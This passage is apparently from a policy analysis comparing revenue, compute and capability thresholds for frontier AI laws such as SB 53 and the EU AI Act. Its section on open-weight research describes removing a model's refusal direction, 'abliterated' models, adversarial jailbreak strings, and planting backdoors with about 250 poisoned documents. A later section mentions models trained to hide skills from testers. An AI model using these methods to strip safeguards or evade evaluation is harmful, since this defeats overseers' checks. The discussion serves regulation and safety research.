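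This is strong evidence for sparing small companies from a broad law, but it applies poorly to frontier developers. The GDPR covered even one-person app businesses, while SB 53 covers only developers that can pay for one of the largest training runs in the world. The GDPR also restricted what companies could do with data, which for many was their product, whereas SB 53 mostly requires documentation. The GDPR is a closer comparison for a proposal to cover every company that adapts an AI model.

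An exempt start-up would save the cost of an audit but could still lose customers to audited suppliers. Websites may have kept Google because it looked like a safe choice, and a bank buying an AI service might similarly prefer a supplier that has been audited.

### French firms that stay below 50 employees

Exemptions can also discourage growth. In France, a firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and follow stricter procedures for collective redundancies. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used records of French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found that an unusually large number had just under 50 employees, with a sharp drop at 50.

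The economists compared this pattern with a model of how large firms would grow without the threshold. They estimated that the rules cost firms above it as much as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour would. They put the total loss at 3.4 per cent of GDP under their main assumptions about French wages, and at 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely. Workers lost the most and small firms gained.

Supporters and critics of size exemptions can both use this result. It shows that the rules were a burden, which is a reason to spare small firms, but also that sparing them kept some productive firms from expanding. Out of Control raises the same worry about SB 53, warning that revenue thresholds can reduce the number of challengers that grow to compete with the largest companies.

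The French effect would probably be weak at SB 53's revenue threshold. A manager can decide not to hire a fiftieth worker, but a start-up whose sales are doubling every few months is unlikely to turn customers away to avoid writing a risk framework. Even if the full duties cost $5 million a year, far more than the European estimates, that would be 1 per cent of revenue at the threshold, and a fast-growing company would soon earn it back.

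Compute thresholds are easier to stay below, because a developer chooses the size of a training run in advance. DeepSeek may have done this with V4-Pro, which was at an estimated 97 per cent of the EU's threshold before later training. But one model is not enough to show this, and DeepSeek had strong reasons to save chips anyway. A researcher could repeat the French method by counting models at each level of compute and looking for a cluster just below 10^25 with a gap above it. The main difficulty is that outsiders' estimates are often too rough to show whether a model is above or below the threshold.

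Increasing duties in smaller steps would weaken the incentive to stay below a threshold. The FRONTIER Act's three tiers do this to some extent. France instead passed a law in 2019 that, for many size thresholds, let firms stay above the threshold for five years before the duties applied. Five years would be far too long in AI, since ChatGPT was only four years old in November 2026.

### How much businesses use open models

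Open models have spread quickly, but the usage figures measure different groups of users.

| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads from Hugging Face, February 2025 to February 2026 (Manhattan Institute) | 41% Chinese open models, 36.5% American | A download may never be used |
| American requests through OpenRouter, August 2026 (House report) | 60% to open models, most of them Chinese | Over-represents small, cost-sensitive developers |
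| Companies using Databricks, November 2026 | 31% to open models, up from 7% in July | Covers one company's customers |

The first row comes from the Manhattan Institute. The second comes from the House report, as summarised by Uren (2026) in Lawfare, and gives the share of tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* attributes the whole 60 per cent to Chinese models, which overstates their share if Uren's account is right. The third row, also a share of tokens, comes from Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*. Databricks sells a platform on which companies run both kinds of model.

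None of these measures captures a company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers. Airbnb, for example, uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls. DoorDash, the food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Both companies told Congress they had paid the developers nothing.

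### How much money open models save

Price is the main attraction of open models, although the size of the saving depends on which models are compared. Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* says that DeepSeek charges $0.28 for a million tokens of output from V4-Flash, while Anthropic charges $25 for Claude Opus 4.8, about 89 times as much, but this compares a small model with a flagship. OpenRouter's analysts put the usual discount for Chinese open models at 60 to 90 per cent, which makes the American flagships 2.5 to ten times as expensive. The gap is smaller still for the best open model, which Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts three points behind the closed leader on a general index, at 60 per cent of the price. Mozilla campaigns for open source, but its estimate of the saving is lower than most.

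Prices per token also exaggerate the saving on a finished job. V4-Flash needs to reason for longer to match V4-Pro on reasoning tests. If it used four times as many tokens as Opus 4.8 on a task, the 89-fold price gap would shrink to about 22-fold. A company that runs its own copy must also pay for hardware and engineers. According to Uren, the House report did not estimate that cost.

The saving is still large for routine work. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) points out that most corporate tasks, such as summarising documents or answering customers, do not need the smartest model. Open weights also create competition between hosts, because anyone with servers can offer the same model. The Manhattan Institute says this pushes the model's price towards the cost of computing.

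Open models also help companies build new products. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so it didn't have to pay for the original training. Airbnb told the committees that open models offered "full flexibility" and closed ones "limited flexibility".

### The November 2026 report to Congress

The House *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) finds that Chinese open models are inexpensive, customisable and close to the frontier, and that the US has no open alternative that competes on price and performance. These findings are more credible because the report favours less use of Chinese models. John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republicans who chair the two committees behind it, published it on 20 November after a seven-month investigation. The House Select Committee on China's announcement of the report says that China is trying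 to get American companies "addicted".

The lawmakers' claims about how widely Chinese models are used deserve more caution, since wider use would strengthen the case for the remedies they propose. According to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, these include banning Chinese models from federal systems and removing them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure.

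The committees also doubt that the low prices will last. They say Chinese developers are running at heavy losses with state support, and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. These risks affect future versions more than current ones, because a developer cannot withdraw the MIT licence from weights it has already published. A company could therefore keep using an old model while it looked for a replacement. DoorDash estimates that replacing one model in a larger system would take six months, but says it could switch away from most of the others more easily. Cursor, whose new owner also develops the competing Grok models, told the committees that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

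Low prices help attackers too. The House report describes breaches at several large South Korean banks in late September and early October. Citing public reports, it says the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

The report also undermines the common argument that exemptions help American open developers compete. These developers have fallen behind even though they owe few safety duties below the compute thresholds and the August review framework reportedly exempts them too. They may need light regulation to catch up, but it has not been enough. The committees recommend giving them public computing power, shared evaluation facilities, lawful access to American frontier models for training, and government customers. Uren, who is sceptical of the report's security warnings, calls this proposal "great".

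### The software industry's appeal

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group for companies that sell software to other businesses, has urged lawmakers to preserve access to open models, saying that many industries were already benefiting, including from lower AI costs. Dille (2026) reported the appeal on 2 December in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

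BSA's August statement, *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026), gives the argument in more detail. BSA says open models let small businesses and non-profits adapt advanced AI to their needs and protect customers from depending on one supplier, so restricting them would raise costs and reduce competition. BSA's members build products on both open and closed models, so they gain when either becomes cheaper. The July industry letter, which Microsoft (2026) also published, adds that open weights spur competition in cloud services and chips.

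In a letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, BSA (2026) recommended narrowly tailored safeguards for frontier models that pose national security risks, and it does not argue that powerful open models should escape all scrutiny. In its August statement, BSA said that policy should "tie responsibility to conduct, not release", because what matters is how an organisation uses a model. Taken literally, this principle would count equally against special testing duties for open models and against exempting a model because its developer published the weights.

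Nvidia's Jensen Huang accepts testing more directly, although his company now owns Hugging Face, which distributes open models. In a statement defending open models, he wrote that both open and closed AI should come with "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards" (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps*).

### What researchers can do only with the weights

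Researchers who can only query a closed model see only its answers. With a model's weights, they can also record and change the calculations behind each answer, and retrain the model. They can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, whereas a company may alter or retire a closed one without notice.

Andy Arditi and colleagues used this access to study how models refuse requests. For *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), they gave 13 open chat models harmful and harmless instructions and compared the models' internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers. The average difference between the two sets gave them a direction, meaning a pattern of change in those numbers. The models largely stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers removed this pattern, and refused harmless ones when they added it.

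The study showed developers how fragile refusal training is, which they could not have learned from refusal rates alone. It also gave everyone a cheap way to undo that training. People now use similar methods to produce "abliterated" models, and Tom's Hardware reports that anyone can go to Hugging Face and download a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro without its safeguards.

Research on open models can also expose weaknesses in closed ones. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues looked for strings of odd characters that would make a model obey a forbidden request. They used an open model's weights to calculate which changes to a string would make the model more likely to comply, repeating this many times. Some of the strings also worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, although they rarely worked on Anthropic's Claude 2. The researchers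 warned the companies before publishing.

Security researchers can also use the weights to check whether a behaviour comes from the model or from the service around it. According to the Manhattan Institute, CAISI ran the downloaded weights of DeepSeek's models itself and found that they still repeated more inaccurate Chinese government narratives than American models did. The behaviour therefore came from the models and not just from a filter on DeepSeek's website.

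Releasing a model's weights does not disclose its training data. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. The Manhattan Institute cites work by Anthropic and AISI showing that as few as 250 poisoned documents can plant a "backdoor", a harmful behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. The missing information limits research on this kind of hidden sabotage, because researchers who cannot search the training data have to find the trigger some other way.

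Universities rarely need an exemption for the models they train themselves. Each of the *Deep Ignorance* models, for example, took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train by the usual formula, less than a four-thousandth of California's threshold and below even the EU's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model. But academics need companies to keep publishing models larger than universities can afford to train.

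### Whether the benefits justify skipping tests

These arguments support exempting small developers from annual audits and long documents, but not exempting highly capable models from testing. Most of the benefits come from publishing the weights, and a model that passes a test can still be published. If Alibaba had tested Qwen for hacking ability before releasing it, Airbnb would have saved the same money, and Arditi and colleagues could have run the same experiments.

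Testing delays a release, which is a disadvantage in an industry where open models trail the frontier by only a few months. But GLM-5.3 remained one of the leading open models after Z.ai delayed its release by two weeks for outside evaluation. A law could limit the delay by letting the developer publish if the reviewer had not finished within, say, 30 days. That would also protect developers from waiting in a queue, but it would let an untested model through whenever the reviewer fell behind.

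The conflict is harder to avoid when a model fails. If the developer keeps the weights private, companies can't host their own copies, researchers can't examine it and rival hosts can't push its price down. The developer may also lose the free publicity of an open release.

How much the public loses depends on what it would have used the model for. A business that summarises support calls can keep using an older or weaker model. Defenders may lose more. However, the model that Hugging Face used after the July attack was no better at hacking than closed models already on sale, so a reviewer might well have approved it. Researchers could do much of their work on weaker models, but they would particularly want to study dangerous skills that appear only in the strongest ones. The developer could give a few researchers supervised access.

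Opponents of mandatory testing have a stronger argument that an official who can block a release can also favour well-connected companies or use safety as an excuse for trade policy. The House report gives some grounds for this fear, because it mixes worries about cyberattacks with worries about China's market share. American developers would also face delays that Chinese developers could avoid. Published test criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal would reduce the danger of abuse, but not the disadvantage against China. Requiring developers to test their models and publish the results, without letting officials block releases, would avoid most of the danger of abuse and still give defenders advance warning.

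### Paying for tests with public money

If the objection to testing is its cost, the government could pay. AISI and CAISI already test open models at public expense, usually after release. Spending $2 million on each of the ten most capable open models, enough to attempt something like OpenAI's worst-case study, would cost a government $20 million a year. For comparison, according to the House report, Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace Chinese telecoms equipment it had been warned about years earlier.

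Public testing would be especially useful for small developers, because a government institute can use the same tests and staff for many models. Outsiders could also compare the results, which they can't do when each company designs its own tests. The institute would need the model weights before release and would have to protect them from theft, so some developers would hesitate to hand them over.

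The committees' proposal for American open models combines public computing power with shared facilities for evaluation. Congress could use the computing power to encourage cooperation by requiring any developer that accepts it to have its model tested before release. Like the Manhattan Institute's antitrust proposal, this would not cover developers that turned down the offer.

Governments can also subsidise compliance while leaving the duty in place. The EU AI Act gives small companies free access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can develop and test products under official supervision, and requires certification bodies to consider a company's size when setting fees. A similar scheme could pay for a small frontier developer's audits. Eligibility should depend on funding as well as sales, because a company like Safe Superintelligence could pay its own auditor despite having no known revenue.

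## Whether rules tied to capability would track risk better

A government that tested models at public expense could also use the results to decide which developers have further duties. Under a capability trigger, duties begin when tests show that a model can do specified dangerous things, regardless of its developer, cost or method of release. Such a rule could address Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 regulated cost and computation instead of actual risks.

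### What a capability trigger has to specify

Some laws already regulate products based on test results. American law, for example, limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million. Bommasani and colleagues cite this as a precedent for AI rules based on test results. But lead is easier to measure than AI capability, because a model's score depends on the tools it can use, the instructions it gets, the number of attempts it has and whether it refuses.

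A law tied to capability has to specify who tests a model, which version they test and when, what score brings the model under the law, and what the developer must then do. For example, a public institute could test every model before release, with its refusals removed, on a simulated company network, and the law could cover any model that takes over the network in at least a quarter of its attempts.

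If the institute makes only ten attempts, luck matters a lot. A model with a true success rate of 10 per cent would succeed three or more times, and so test positive, in about 7 per cent of cases. A much more dangerous model with a true rate of 40 per cent would succeed twice or less, and so test negative, in about 17 per cent of cases. With 100 attempts, both errors become rarer than one in 1,000. Those attempts would cost about $4,600 at the $46 a run that AISI estimated for GLM-5.2.

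A single test can also miss models that pose the kind of danger it is meant to detect. A law covering any model that built a complete exploit in at least 10 per cent of its attempts on ExploitBench would have applied to GLM-5.3, which managed 12 per cent in Anthropic's tests, whatever Z.ai's revenue or licence. But it would have left out Kimi K3, which could not build those exploits but can attack a small company network. Adding tests reduces such misses but increases false alarms. A harmless model with a 7 per cent chance of testing positive on each of five independent tests would have about a 30 per cent chance of testing positive on at least one.

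Where to set the threshold depends partly on what the developer must do after a positive result. A false alarm does little harm if the developer only has to tell the government and warn software suppliers, so the threshold can be low. Requiring the developer to keep the weights private should take much stronger evidence.

### The classified benchmark in the June 2026 order

The closest American equivalent is in the White House's executive order behind the government's voluntary reviews, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to Crowell & Moring, the order gives no compute figure. Instead, it gave security agencies and other officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability, and required them to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises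 in electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models have reached that level after consulting other officials.

A developer can ask for this decision while still building the model. If the answer is yes, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", a select group with early access. An earlier plan would have allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that during the review the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did.

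A positive result does not allow the government to stop a release, because the order does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance. Officials use the benchmark only to decide which models to ask to see.

The framework that officials previewed in August seems to cover fewer models than the order allows. A covered model must be closed, be state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk, according to Axios. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials said they were then considering adding open-weight models. Officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", according to Fortune's source (2026).

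If "state-of-the-art" means "as good as the best current model", the threshold rises with every better release, which is how a closed model with GLM-5.3's abilities might have avoided review. A threshold meant to track danger should stay at the capability level where the danger begins, and rise only when defences improve.

Keeping the benchmark secret is partly defensible. A Semafor columnist concedes that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods, but argues that the science of AI safety is too young for the government to be hiding much. He thinks the main purpose is to give officials early notice of what is coming, including for offensive operations they would want to keep private anyway. Secret questions also stop developers from training for the test. But officials could publish the pass mark and describe the skills they test without publishing the questions.

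The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, while officials keep the final decision. These centres don't depend on AI companies for money, but they are less independent of the Defense Department, which sponsors several of them and contains the NSA. Even so, a second group of experts could notice a badly designed test.

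### Deciding which models to test

A capability trigger is circular because someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law covers it. Testing every model would be wasteful. Hugging Face hosts more than 150,000 models built from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. Ten attempts on AISI's simulated network cost about $460 with GLM-5.2. At that price, running the same test on all of these Qwen-based models would cost about $70 million, nearly all of it spent on harmless models.

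The best reply is to use compute as a first filter. Developers would have to run a short test on any model above a low compute threshold, and would face further requirements only if the test found signs of dangerous capabilities. This also avoids a problem in the early version of SB 1047, which asked developers to judge a model's capabilities before they had trained it.

But some safety measures have to be taken before a model can be tested. Bommasani and colleagues note that a developer can hardly follow rules on training data if it learns only after deployment that they apply. A requirement to filter dangerous biological text out of training data would have to depend on compute or on the developer's plans for the model.

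### Tests that understate ability

A good score shows that a model can do something, but a model may score badly on a task it can do if the testers did not elicit its full ability. The planned release version of gpt-oss, for example, scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer. A developer that wants to avoid duties also has a reason to test less thoroughly.

A law can reduce this problem by requiring tests on a version of the model that has good tools and does not refuse requests, and by letting someone other than the developer run them. Bommasani and colleagues warn against letting the targets of a rule decide whether it covers them, citing an earlier New York AI law with which many may not have complied. Test results can be easier to check than compute figures, because another laboratory with access to the model can repeat the test, while checking a compute figure may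 require monitoring the developer's data centres.

The pass mark can also include a safety margin. If a model becomes dangerous at a success rate of 50 per cent, and better tools typically add 15 percentage points within a year, the law could set the mark at 35 per cent. That would cover some models that never become dangerous. It would still miss a model that its developer had trained to hide a skill from testers, so unannounced tests and whistleblower protection would matter more than under a compute rule.

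### Benchmarks that go out of date

Models learn the answers to public tests, and they improve so quickly that a difficult benchmark can become useless within a year or two. Regulators can slow this by keeping the questions private. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a recent example, DualChem, which the data company Scale AI developed with CAISI (now CAISSI). It contains 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm, such as how to synthesise a substance. Scale tested about 30 models. On average they answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67 per cent.

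That leaves room to tell better models from worse ones. But private questions can still leak, because querying a closed model on the developer's servers reveals them to the developer. DualChem also measures answers, so like the written biology tests, it can't show what a novice could do in a laboratory.

A statute would be a better safeguard if it named the dangerous ability and let an agency choose and replace the tests. A standard such as "can take over a defended company network without expert help" will remain meaningful long after any particular simulation is obsolete.

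An outdated benchmark is also easier to notice than an outdated compute threshold. As more models pass an old test, the law covers more of them, and developers of harmless models will complain. When training needs less compute, dangerous models fall below a compute threshold, and their developers have no duty to tell anybody.

### Knowing the duties in advance

A company needs to know what a law will require before it spends millions of dollars on training. It can work this out in advance under a compute threshold, but not under the August framework. Mondaq advises developers to assess whether their models are likely to meet the order's threshold, but this is hard to do because the threshold is classified.

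Most of this uncertainty comes from secrecy rather than from capability testing itself. A regulator could publish the pass mark and practice questions, which developers could try on partly trained versions of a model. The right to ask the NSA about a model under development also helps, if the answer comes quickly. But companies were told to submit versions as close to release as possible, so the answer may come late.

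Some uncertainty would remain because nobody can predict exactly which skills a new model will have. A law can make this tolerable by imposing duties that a developer can carry out after a positive test result, such as tightening security or delaying a launch. It could also state in advance what each result would require. Bommasani and colleagues suggest building on the capability thresholds that companies already publish in their safety frameworks.

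### Testing before an open release

A test that finds a dangerous capability is of limited use once thousands of people have downloaded the weights. According to Axios, the August framework says that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release.

The remedy is to test open models before publication, as Z.ai did when it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. The capability threshold for open models should also be lower, as Tse and colleagues recommend. If a foreign developer refuses to take part, software suppliers can still learn from a test after release what attackers can now do, and the results could trigger duties for large hosting companies. Testing after release would not stop private use, but neither would a compute or revenue threshold.

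### How the California report compares thresholds

Bommasani and colleagues sort thresholds into four kinds and compare them by when the quantity each one uses becomes known, how easily people can agree on a measurement of it, and whether outsiders can check it. The table summarises the comparison.

| Threshold based on | Example | When it becomes known | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Before training | Generally undesirable, since small firms can build risky models and large firms may only be experimenting |
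| Cost | Training compute | Estimated before training | Unsuitable alone, but useful as a first filter |
| The model | Success at finding software flaws | After training | Promising, but it is unclear which tests to trust |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | After deployment | Promising, but developers may lack the data, especially for open models |

The quantities that best track a model's danger are the last to become known. This is one reason Bommasani and colleagues reject using a single threshold for all purposes.

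The number of users is a poor guide to the risk of the catastrophes in SB 53, because an attacker needs only one copy and a model with few customers could be the most dangerous on the market. Impact thresholds suit harms that grow with use, such as unfair hiring decisions. That leaves compute and tests, which complement each other well because compute gives an early, crude estimate of risk and tests later give a more precise one.

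### A low filter followed by short tests

Suppose 200 models a year exceed a compute threshold of 10^24 FLOP, and ten are dangerous. A short test costs $10,000, and a thorough one costs $2 million. These numbers are invented, although $2 million is the figure used earlier for a test like OpenAI's worst-case study.

Testing all 200 models thoroughly would cost $400 million. Giving them all the short test would cost $2 million, and the regulator could reserve the thorough test for those that did worryingly well. If the short test caught nine of the ten dangerous models and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the 190 harmless ones, 28 models would go on to the thorough test, for a total cost of $58 million.

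Of that, $38 million would pay for thorough tests of the 19 harmless models. The short test's accuracy therefore matters more than its price. Doubling its price would add $2 million, while halving the share of harmless models it flags would save about $19 million.

Developers could afford the filter too. At Heim and Koessler's prices, 10^24 FLOP costs about $700,000, so a $10,000 test would add less than 2 per cent. A second filter based on research spending could cover laboratories whose compute figures were hard to check. Neither filter would catch the narrow biological tools described earlier, which would need a separate rule based on their training data or intended purpose.

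### Designation and rebuttal in the EU

As written, the EU's rules already use capability as the legal test for systemic risk and treat compute as evidence of capability. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which officials evaluate with suitable tools, including benchmarks. Training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption that it has those capabilities.

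The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, after considering the criteria in Annex XIII. The first criteria listed in Springlex's *Annex XIII* (2024) are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and compute. Officials may infer compute from cost, training time or energy use. Bommasani and colleagues mention other criteria, including benchmark results and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users.

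An independent scientific panel may alert the Commission if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk or meets the conditions for systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* explains that designation is meant for models that the Commission didn't previously know met the requirements, or whose providers failed to notify it.

Providers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can contest the presumption that their models pose systemic risk, but they carry the burden of proof. Under *Article 52*, the European Commission must reject a provider's arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated and the provider has not shown that its model poses no systemic risk. Proving that a model can't do something is difficult because weak tests can miss capabilities, so a rebuttal needs good evidence that the testers tried hard to find them.

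Below the threshold, the burden of proof falls on the Commission, and a developer does not have to run safety tests until the Commission has grounds to designate its model. For open models, the evidence may come from outside institutes such as AISI, which can test public weights and publish the results. A closed model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP could go unnoticed for longer, although officials can request its technical file.

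Another problem with designation is that the Act compares a model with the most advanced ones, so a model can be dangerous without qualifying on capability. To designate a model such as GLM-5.3, which trailed newer closed models at hacking in general, the Commission might have to rely on its popularity instead, but user numbers are hard to find for downloadable models. It would be simpler to let the Commission designate any model that passed a fixed test of dangerous ability. Developers of models below 10^25 FLOP could then be required to run the short test, which would provide the evidence that designation now lacks.

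### California's yearly review

SB 53 relies on a yearly review by the Department of Technology and gives officials no power to designate a model. According to Latham & Watkins, the department must assess whether the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" still reflect the latest technology and research. The department could recommend lowering the compute threshold or adding a capability test.

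The Legislature would then have to pass a bill, and Reason Foundation is not certain that the department would persuade it to. Even if lawmakers were willing and followed SB 53's timetable, a recommendation made in January 2027 would lead to a bill that passed in September and took effect in January 2028. Over that year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of three on Ho and colleagues' estimate and by a factor of six on Epoch's.

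California could shorten the delay by letting the department change the definitions itself unless the Legislature objected within, say, 60 days. Companies would worry that officials might suddenly expand the law. Lawmakers could address this by limiting the department's power to a short testing duty and keeping decisions about audits and penalties for themselves.

The state also needs people who can run the tests. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi (2026) co-wrote, concludes that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. It also treats the choice of which companies to cover as an early decision that will shape the law for years. The report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people unprotected. A short test for a wider group of developers would ease this dilemma, because it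 would produce evidence while committing the state to little else.

### Duties that depend on capability, paperwork that depends on size

A law can use both capability and company size if each serves a different purpose. Test results could determine what a developer must do to prevent harm, while revenue could determine how much documentation it must write and who pays. The table shows one possible version.

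| Test result | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | One-page summary of the test | Summary and a yearly risk framework |
| Dangerous ability found | Safeguards before release, a short report and a publicly funded audit | The same safeguards, a full report and an audit at its own expense |

SB 53's lighter tier also reduces paperwork for smaller firms, but it excuses them from explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. The version in the table would keep paperwork light while still ensuring that dangerous models are examined.

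A start-up whose model tested positive for a dangerous skill might not be able to afford strong security. It could release a weaker version, offer the model through a larger company's servers or accept public help, and any of these could leave it worse off than a richer rival. This would harm competition, but the burden would fall on the few developers whose models tested positive, whereas lowering the existing thresholds would burden every developer above the new ones.

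### Five rules applied to six invented models

The following profiles are invented, although some resemble developers discussed earlier. "Dangerous" means that the model poses the danger the law is aimed at.

| Model | Release | Developer's revenue | Training compute | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Closed | $20 billion | 5 × 10^26 | Yes |
| B | Closed | $8 billion | 2 × 10^25 | No |
| C | Open | $100 million | 8 × 10^24 | Yes |
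| D | Closed | None | 3 × 10^26 | Yes |
| E | Open | $10 billion | 2 × 10^26 | No |
| F | Open | None | 10^23 | Yes |

Each rule decides which models face the law's full duties:

- **Open-release exemption:** covers every closed model and no open one.
- **Revenue:** covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue.
- **Compute:** covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.
- **Capability:** tests every model and covers those that test positive.
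- **Combined:** tests only models above 10^24 FLOP and covers those that test positive.

The middle columns assume that the test is always right. The last two assume that it misses C's dangerous ability, perhaps because the testers used poor tools, but is right about the rest.

| Rule | Models covered | Misses | False alarms | Misses if the test fails on C | False alarms if the test fails on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
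| Open-release exemption | A, B, D | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Revenue | A, B, E | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Compute | A, D, E | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Capability | A, C, D, F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Combined | A, C, D | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The capability rule makes no errors only because the exercise assumes a perfect test. The combined rule misses F, a small open model similar to a narrow biological tool, because nobody tests it. But the combined rule requires one fewer test, and in a real market with thousands of tiny models it would avoid a great many.

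When the test fails on C, the combined rule misses C and F, the same models the compute rule misses. Its only remaining advantage is that it spares E, a harmless model from a rich company. Most of the case for replacing compute with capability therefore depends on whether testers can find dangerous skills in models like C, which has modest compute, open weights and a developer with little money for evaluation.

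The exercise can't show how often each rule would misclassify real models, because that depends on how many of them resemble each profile. Four of the six profiles are dangerous, which is far too high a share, and a different selection would change the ranking. If rich companies had built all the dangerous models, the revenue rule would miss none of them. The table also counts every miss equally, although one dangerous model could do far more harm than another, and it leaves out the cost of testing B and E.

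It also assumes that developers don't react to the rules. Some might train just below 10^26 FLOP to avoid the compute rule, or publish their weights to claim the open-release exemption. Whether a law makes the models it covers safe depends on what it requires.
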